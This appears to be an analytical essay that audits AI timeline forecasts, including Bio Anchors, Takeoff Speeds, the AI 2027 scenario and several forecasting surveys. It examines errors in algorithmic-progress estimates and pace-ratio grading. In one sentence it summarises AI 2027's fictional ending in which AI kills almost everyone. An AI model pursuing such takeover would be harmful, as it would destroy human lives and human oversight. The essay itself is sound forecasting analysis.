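Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that level, so the compute required halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra also had a summary of a 2013 study of six other fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

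A halving time of 16 months equals progress of about 68% a year. Cotra reduced this to roughly 30% for two reasons. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so researchers can work on it directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control.

On a log scale, about 70% of the error comes from the gap between the study's 1.68x and the later estimate of 3.0x, and the other 30% comes from Cotra's reduction of 1.68x to 1.3x. If Cotra had used the study's figure unchanged, the forecast for effective compute would have been about 4.7x a year, still less than half of what happened.

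Alexander attributes the first part to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while advancing the best models remained hard and left more room for improvement.

Cotra warned readers that algorithmic progress had received the least time of the report's four main components, that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that many readers would want to change it. An auditor in 2020 could therefore have identified the weakest number from the caveats alone, but not the direction of the error, since Cotra expected some readers to want slower progress and others faster.

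Davidson knew that most studies of particular fields found algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years and called this conservative. Elsewhere in the same report, Davidson argues that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year, partly because software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year. Davidson used the slower rate for the AGI forecast to allow for the difficulty of AGI, but estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Because Davidson took the 2.5-year figure from Cotra, the two forecasts' agreement on algorithmic progress reflects a single judgement.

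### Two audits that disagree

Alexander's review draws on a 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model, which it credits to John Crox. The two audits give different figures for what the forecasters expected and for what happened.

| | Alexander's review (2026) | Crox's update (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6x | 2.5x |
| Observed yearly growth | 10.7x | about 12x |
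| Date before correction | 2053 (Cotra), 2043 (Davidson) | 2040 |
| Date with new growth figures only | 2030 | late 2034 |

The two observed figures both include 3x a year for algorithms and differ only in growth in training compute, which is 3.6x a year in one and about 4x in the other. With Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 5x for training compute, effective compute would have grown 15x a year.

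The expected figures differ because neither model has a single growth rate. Up to 2025, Cotra's inputs grow 2.2x a year for spending, 1.32x for operations per dollar and 1.3x for algorithms. Their product is 3.8x, close to Alexander's figure. After 2025, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, which lowers the product to 2.4x. In Davidson's summary, effective compute grows about 5x a year just after investors wake up to AI's potential, then slows to 2.5x once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. Crox's 2.5x comes from the settings of the model's online version. An auditor who quotes one expected rate for such a model needs to state the years it applies to.

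The choice also affects how much of the miss is due to algorithms. Crox's starting values imply growth of about 2x in training compute and 1.25x in algorithms. When these are measured against 4x and 3x, algorithms account for 56% of the miss, compared with 76% in Alexander's version.

The larger disagreement is about the date. Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. But by Crox's own account, the new growth figures moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from a new estimate of how much work AI could already do.

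Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude of effective FLOP between 1% and full automation, so this assumption also determines how much full automation requires. With current systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP, full automation would need 2 × 10^32 instead of 10^36, a 5,000-fold reduction. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The published headline forecast of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

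The two changes save about six and eight years separately but only about 12 together, because any given increase takes less time when growth is faster. A 5,000-fold increase takes about nine years at 2.5x a year and less than three and a half at 12x.

Crox called the new growth figures uncontroversial and the 2.5% more debatable. The 2.5% was based on tests such as METR's, in which the best models of 2024 matched researchers who had about four hours for a task, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. So about half of the correction comes from measured growth and half from a rough judgement about what AI could do in 2024.

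### Did one parameter decide the result?

Alexander concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to present expectations. The table supports this with a rough calculation. It shows the distance, which Alexander puts at about twelve orders of magnitude, divided by each growth rate, starting in 2020 and assuming the rate stays constant.

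| Inputs corrected | Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Training compute only | 4.7x | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3x | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7x | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the ten years. At the original speed of progress, making Cotra's compute requirement for AGI 50,000 times smaller also saves about 8.5 years, and Cotra's anchors differ from one another by far more than a factor of 50,000. Auditors have measured the speed of progress since 2020, but they still cannot check the requirement, because nobody has trained a model that everyone accepts as AGI. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds only if Cotra's requirement was about right.

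Hadshar ran a similar exercise and found that a different input had the largest effect. Putting the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because their figures implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, rather than Cotra's 2.5. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years. Hadshar also tried 2.7 years, to allow for the narrowness of image classification, and the results barely changed.

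Algorithmic progress hardly mattered in one test and dominated the other because the tests used different values. Halving times of 1.6 and 2.7 years correspond to yearly progress of 1.5x and 1.3x. The later estimate of 3x corresponds to a halving time of about 0.6 years, well outside that range. Sensitivity analysis, in which a forecaster varies one input while holding the others fixed, shows how much that input matters only over the range the forecaster tries.

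Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and the price of compute. He also correctly predicted, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Alexander suggests that using distributions might have exposed the crucial inputs and widened the range of dates.

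Davidson's work partly tests that suggestion, because it did use distributions. In its 10,000 simulations, AGI had a 10% chance of arriving before about 2030, hardly more than in Cotra's model. Davidson also ranked the inputs by their importance to the time between partial and full automation. The training requirement for AGI came first, the gap between partial and full automation second, and the return on software research fourth. The ranking might be different for the date of AGI, but this formal analysis did not single out algorithmic progress. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034.

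Varying a model's inputs also leaves its structure untested. The Takeoff Speeds code derives the compute needed for the first few percent of automation from the size of the gap between 20% and full automation. Suppose a user decides that full automation needs 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the requirement for 20% automation alone. The code then cuts the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of 12, and the modelled surge in investment starts about two and a half years earlier, although the user has learned nothing about early automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, reports that changes to the team's model structure moved its date for fully automated coding by three to five years, more than new data had.

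### Objections to the whole method

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since enough cheap computing will eventually meet any requirement. Alexander replies that the model is still useful for calculating when this happens, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost in passing, that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single paper and spent time on the wrong things.

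Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, rejected the method altogether because he did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better sooner. He also invoked "Platt's law", that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away whenever they are writing. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* counters that comparing Cotra's forecast with earlier biological ones does little to undermine it, and treats her report as one aid to judging dates. Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s,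 which now looks far better than most predictions of the time.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date, but he also thinks no new approach has overturned the calculation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees with the second claim and cites test-time compute, which means letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the last, so much of the recent progress must have come from something other than more training compute. A commenter on the essay replies that test-time compute provided about two years of progress almost for free but soon costs more than hiring people.

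This criticism of Cotra's model has some merit, but Davidson had already included the factor. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Allowing for this trade-off made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, but the anchors are rival hypotheses, and some are hard to take seriously. For example, more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result. If so, the strange anchors neither distorted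 the result much nor added much evidence, and the distance depends mainly on one comparison with the brain.

A corrected model may also only reproduce what people now believe. Alexander remarks that the date of 2030 matches current opinion, but that is weak support if whoever made the corrections knew which answer would look reasonable. Another comment on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the same charge against the original report, arguing that an institution can commission 169 pages of equations and still get a conclusion that does not shock it.

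Crox's update allowed such choices. To obtain 3x software progress, Crox kept Davidson's assumption about the returns to research and raised the growth of research inputs from about 18% to 140% a year. Crox chose 140% because it gives the 3x result (2.4^1.25 is about 3), and did not measure how fast those inputs had grown.

The fairest test is to leave the corrected model unchanged and score it on later data. Crox's central scenario projected that the revenue of leading AI companies would rise 3x to 10x in 2025. Revenue for the three companies in the survey described earlier rose 4.8x, which is within the range, but the range is so wide that this was not a demanding test. The fastest scenario projected that AI would be able to automate every cognitive task by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left, it still can't.

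### How firm is the replacement figure?

The estimate that algorithms improve 3x a year comes largely from work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. They then fitted a scaling law with extra terms for time to estimate how much more compute an older model would have needed to match a newer one.

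The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year. Cotra's 30% a year falls outside this interval, while the 16-month halving time for image classifiers falls well inside it. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude would be covered in 2037 at the slow end of the interval and in 2025 at the fast end. Since AGI did not arrive in 2025, the fast end can be right only if AGI requires more orders of magnitude than Alexander assumes.

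Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so their figure omits later stages that have since become much more important.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher rate, stated in its title, at which developers learn to match a capability that some model already has. A commenter thinks this is an overestimate and reads the underlying results as costs falling 16x to 26x a year, but still considers 3x too low for this kind of progress. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The developer of the first AGI would have no such model to learn from, so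 even an accurate catch-up rate would be a poor replacement for Cotra's input.

Others have tried to estimate the total by adding up the savings from individual inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes tests by Hans Gundlach and co-authors of five common refinements to language models, including better ways to encode word order and schedule the learning rate. Together they gave a saving of less than 1.5x. The tests cover inventions only up to mid-2023, and the post allows perhaps another factor of two for tricks they missed. Even with that allowance, the savings are spread over several years and fall far short of 3x a year.

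Gundlach and co-authors' explanation is that the largest gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has little advantage over older designs in small models but a large one in big models. This could also explain why the image classifier study found slower progress, since matching AlexNet takes so little compute that such gains would hardly appear.

Crox's central scenario, in which growth in training compute slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by the early 2030s, shows roughly how much this matters for a forecast. Suppose that all algorithmic progress depends on scale, so that the gain is proportional to compute raised to some power. For 4x compute growth to produce 3x algorithmic progress, the power has to be ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.79. When compute growth slows to 2.5x, algorithmic progress falls to 2.5^0.79, or about 2.1x, and effective compute grows 5.2x a year.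 If algorithmic progress stayed at 3x, effective compute would grow 7.5x. Crox had algorithmic progress slowing to 2.25x for a different reason, that the supply of good researchers might grow more slowly, but its result is close to the one for full dependence on scale.

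## Grading a dated scenario: AI 2027

Bio Anchors forecast one distant date, so its auditors had to work on the inputs. An auditor can grade a scenario much sooner if it gives figures for every few months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this in a story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the race to build advanced AI. Early in 2026, AI help makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Around the end of that year it reaches superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

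Many of the figures an auditor can use are in the footnotes. AI 2027 forecast that by mid-2025, AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. It also forecast that over 2025, AI companies' revenue would triple, yearly spending on data centers would double to $400 billion, and OpenBrain's valuation would reach $1 trillion. OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 would be trained with 10^27 FLOP of compute.

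*AI 2027* relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. From 2027, the scenario depends mainly on AI's own contribution to AI research, and its authors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Any grade given so far is therefore mainly a grade of the extrapolation.

The dates were also earlier than the authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). When they began writing, the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

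### The pace ratio and the dates it gives

The pace ratio is observed progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. In its simplest form it is

> pace ratio = (observed value − starting value) ÷ (predicted value − starting value)

with logarithms in place of the values for anything that grows by multiples. A ratio of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving at half speed. To turn the ratio into a date, the authors stretch the time between publication and the event:

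> revised date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace ratio

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress overall has run at about 0.65 times the pace in the group's scenario. It concludes that, at this pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Simple scaling reproduces these dates if full coding automation comes on 1 January 2027 in the scenario. That is 1.75 years after publication (2025.25), and 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.65 gives December 2027 for the start of the takeoff. The same calculation gives June 2029 for the end. But OpenBrain reaches full coding automation in March 2027 in the scenario, and using mid-March moves the start to April 2028.

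The formula also stretches the takeoff from one year to about a year and a half. Nothing that happened in 2025 is evidence for a slower takeoff, because its speed depends on how much AI helps with research once it can do most of the work. The group expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so it made a further adjustment that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

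Applied in reverse, the formula gives the pace the authors expected. Their timelines model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.53. Lifland's own median, after allowing for things the model might have missed, was 2030, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4 at most. A score of 0.65 is a miss for the scenario as written, but it represents a faster pace than the authors' median forecasts implied.

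### The components in February 2026

The overall figure combines measures that moved at very different speeds.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 (2.5 of 13 points) |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 | about a third |
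| 80% time horizon for coding | two versions of the curve | between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI's effect on research speed | a steady rise | near the original starting value | well behind |
| Compute | several measures | largest training run possibly behind | mostly on pace |

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared, so its valuation took about six months to make a gain that the scenario had expected to take about two. The compute row is uncertain because companies disclose so little. The group's best guess is that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

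The pace score for SWE-bench depends on when the auditor checks. By the end of 2025 the best result was 81%, so models had gained nine of the 13 predicted points, or 0.69 of the predicted improvement. But this took about nine months instead of three, so the pace was only about 0.23 of the one predicted, hardly better than at midyear. When a result arrives late, the auditor needs to compare how long it took with how long it was predicted to take, because any steady improvement will eventually reach the predicted value and appear to have been on schedule.

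### How the choices move the verdict

The group averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes largely from compute, which accounts for seven of the predictions. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%.

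Averaging by category is better here because the compute predictions depend on the same few construction programs and chip orders, so their errors are correlated. The group also gives another reason, which is that its main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and the capability measures test that directly. Still, the choice of average shifts the resulting timeline a lot. The table applies the formula to each average and to the top of a later range.

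| Pace ratio | Source | Coding automation, counted from 1 January 2027 | Counted from mid-March 2027 | Superintelligence, counted from end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | February, lowest category figure | April 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | February, headline | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | February, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
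| 0.84 | February, median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | August, top of range | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |

Averaging pace ratios tends to give early dates. Suppose one measure moves at 0.5 times the predicted pace and another at 1.5 times. Their mean is 1, which suggests no delay. But the first takes twice as long as predicted and the second two-thirds as long, so on average they take 1.33 times as long, which is a pace of 0.75. If we average the times instead, a measure that barely moves dominates the average because its time is almost infinite.

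The time-horizon score depends on which prediction is graded. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so its curve did not match any actual run of the timelines model. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The relevant figure is 1.04 for testing the model and 0.66 for testing what readers were told in April 2025. An auditor who accepts the corrected curve should remember that the correction came after some of the results. In an average of five equally weighted categories, the choice of figure would change the total by nearly eight points.

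Revising a forecast's starting value also complicates grading. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, partly because a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then close to its original assumption for the start of the scenario. To use invented numbers, suppose the forecast was that AI's speedup of research would rise from 1.2x to 1.4x over a year, and the later estimate is that it rose from 1.0x to 1.2x. Progress is zero if measured from the original starting value, but exactly on pace if measured from the revised one.

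The level is a year behind whether the starting value or the rate was wrong, but the delay will keep growing only if the rate was wrong. The group included the low score because progress on this measure is behind the scenario's schedule, though it conceded that "pace" describes the miss poorly. A better record would show errors in the starting value and the rate separately, as with the revenue survey in the first section.

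### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Using 75%, Kokotajlo estimated that AI would reach Automated Coder in mid-2027. This is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation again starts from 1 January 2027, but Automated Coder is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, so an earlier date has some justification here.

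The rise from February is smaller than it looks. February's 65% came from a single choice of measures and averages, while the new range covers several. Different choices in February gave results from 58% to 84%, so the midpoint of the range rose from about 71% to 80%.

Because the ratio is cumulative, even that would mean progress sped up markedly in 2026. At 71%, reality had covered 6.4 months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 80%, it had covered 13.2 months by mid-August. The difference is 6.8 months of scenario in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of about 0.9. If the starting point is February's headline figure of 65% instead, the pace for 2026 is almost exactly 1.

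But the list of predictions had changed too. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and began scoring AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. If SWE-bench had counted as 0.19, dropping it alone would raise February's mean of individual predictions from 0.75 to 0.79. Also dropping four compute predictions that were exactly on pace would lower the mean to 0.71. So the changes to the list could have raised or lowered the result.

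Statisticians who compile price indexes have the same problem when they replace goods in the basket, and they solve it by pricing both baskets on the same date. An auditor could score February's list again with August's data. Any change from February's score would then be due to events, and any remaining difference from August's score would be due to the new list. Retiring old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, since newer ones cover the whole period since publication, but it is a mistake when compiling a track record, which should include the early misses.

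Some of the rise was real. In April, between the two gradings, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half, as the group had assumed.

The largest miss in August was public salience, a survey measure of how prominent AI is in people's minds, which had made no progress. It belongs in a grade of the story, but it has little bearing on the date of Automated Coder, because public attention does not make models improve faster. The scenario's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also wrong about the Chinese government, which had neither merged the country's AI projects nor concentrated its chips in one zone. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would lag American ones by about six months, which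 was close to the lag of about seven months measured on the ECI.

By late November the AI Futures Project had published no further grading. Its next grading should leave less room for choice, because in February the group named measures to track and gave the scenario's values for the end of 2026. Those values include $55 billion of annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company, and AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. But the 80% time horizon still has two targets. A run of the old model gives about three working weeks, and a run of the newer one, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, gives about a year. An auditor would have to choose one target before looking at the data.

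### Self-grading and outside assessments

Authors who grade their own forecast decide which sentences count as predictions and what would fulfil them. In February the AI 2027 group chose the less flattering average for its headline and published its scores in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate them. It was more generous with the qualitative predictions, most of which it judged to be on pace. Some of these were already true in April 2025, so a forecast of no change would have scored just as well on them. One example, which the group admitted was easy, is that AI companies train models to follow a written specification. A more demanding prediction, that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind, missed because the gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months.

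FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, so its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is only partly an outside view. The *Update* describes a story as hard to score and looks instead for real events that resemble the scenario. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to about 40 organizations. FutureSearch places the scenario's passage on military contracts in early 2026, but *AI 2027* has it in late 2026, so the real contract came more than a year early. The restricted release came about nine months before the scenario's counterpart in January 2027.

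These events suggest the scenario was too slow, while the numerical grades suggest it was too fast. The events are weaker evidence, because a reader who searches a long story for matches will find some, and FutureSearch did not count the mismatches, though it did note how little had been heard from China. Its own median forecast for the superhuman coder moved only from 2032 to 2031, which corresponds to about a third of the scenario's pace.

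That is compatible with a measured pace of 75% so far. FutureSearch expects research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress later, and the graded measures would not show those delays yet. Kokotajlo expects AI research to accelerate as AI does more of it. Forecasters can therefore accept the same grade and still disagree by several years about the date.

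The average is also a poor guide to any single quantity. Applying 0.65 to the revenue forecast would have made it worse, because revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast while benchmark scores were far behind. Respondents to the 2025 revenue survey also underestimated revenue and overestimated benchmark scores, expecting 88% on SWE-bench Verified when the result was 81%. Both sets of forecasters apparently misjudged the link between test scores and sales, which is a different error from expecting everything to happen too soon.

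High revenue also doesn't prove that capability is ahead of the scores. The AI Futures Project points out that revenue also depends on companies' margins and on how much of their compute they use to serve customers. In August it nevertheless used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when Automated Coder would arrive. The other two, time horizons and the speedup in coding, gave similar dates. This agreement counts for less because the authors chose the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

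## Scoring surveys, tournaments and public predictions

*AI 2027* records the judgement of five people. Surveys and tournaments collect answers to the same questions from hundreds of people, so an auditor can check whether forecasters shared an error and whether any group avoided it.

### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters whose inputs moved the Bio Anchors forecast to 2090 were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that followed.

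| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. If the outcomes were linked as strongly as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest figure in the column, which is 2.3% for superforecasters. The superforecasters still missed badly, but their result is closer to one bad miss than to four separate ones.

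Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

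Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumes no change or one that assumes the current trend continues, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on existential risk.

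### The AI Digest survey

The revenue survey discussed in earlier sections also covered benchmarks, risk levels and public opinion. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its own newsletter, and asked them to forecast where these measures would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were a self-selected group that already expected rapid progress.

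The last column below gives the pace ratio used earlier to grade *AI 2027*, with logarithms for revenue.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
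| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because its starting value was too high, which offset most of the error from underestimating growth. The 24% starting value was OpenAI's own measurement of its o3 model, but Epoch AI measured the outcome, and Epoch's tests of o3 gave at most about 18.7%. On Epoch's measure, scores rose 22 points, while the median respondent had expected 16.

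The RE-Bench forecast may have been slightly too low. The outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some rival models that might have done better. For SWE-bench, some respondents reasoned from an older starting figure of 55%, because the organisers updated the reference figures only several weeks after the survey opened. Measured from 55%, the pace was 0.78, still slower than forecast.

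Respondents' explanations show why their Cybench forecasts were too low. Some called the tasks hard without extrapolating past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Cautious forecasters made a similar error on OSWorld. They thought it required visual skills that language models lacked, but a model can do many of the tasks without looking at a screen. On SWE-bench, people argued that companies would train hard for the test and that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

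The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges. These contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%, but hundreds of ranges for the same seven outcomes provide at most seven independent tests of calibration.

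### Splitting the revenue error

Revenue was the largest underestimate in dollars and the easiest to take apart. Respondents had started from $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, and their median forecast implied growth of 3.40x instead of 4.75x. On a log scale the two errors add up exactly:

> ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.40)
>
> 0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33

The stale start therefore accounts for 48% of the miss and growth for 52%.

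This split assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion for a year-end figure. The figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, so anyone who noticed the date had about 16 months of growth to forecast instead of 12. For that person, $16 billion implies growth of only 2.5x a year, and the whole error lies in the growth rate because the starting value was right. Many respondents expected growth of 2x to 3x a year, which gives $9 billion to $14 billion over 12 months and $12 billion to $20 billion over 16 months. The 16-month range fits the median better, but the evidence is limited because only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts.

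Confusing annualized revenue with the year's total would also have produced low answers. Nine of the 33 explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, so this confusion probably explains little of the miss.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. The panel includes about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, so their track records are not in AI.

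In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared LEAP forecasts, including his own, with results up to October. The table adds the panel's medians from the institute's reports.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Todd | Others | Recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
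| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 23% | experts 14% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue | $225 billion (leading AI companies) | superforecasters $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $100 billion in July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The programming result is noisy because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, which is compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 62%. The forecast still missed, because the question concerned the best recorded score, but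 the result does not show that AI was five years ahead of the forecast.

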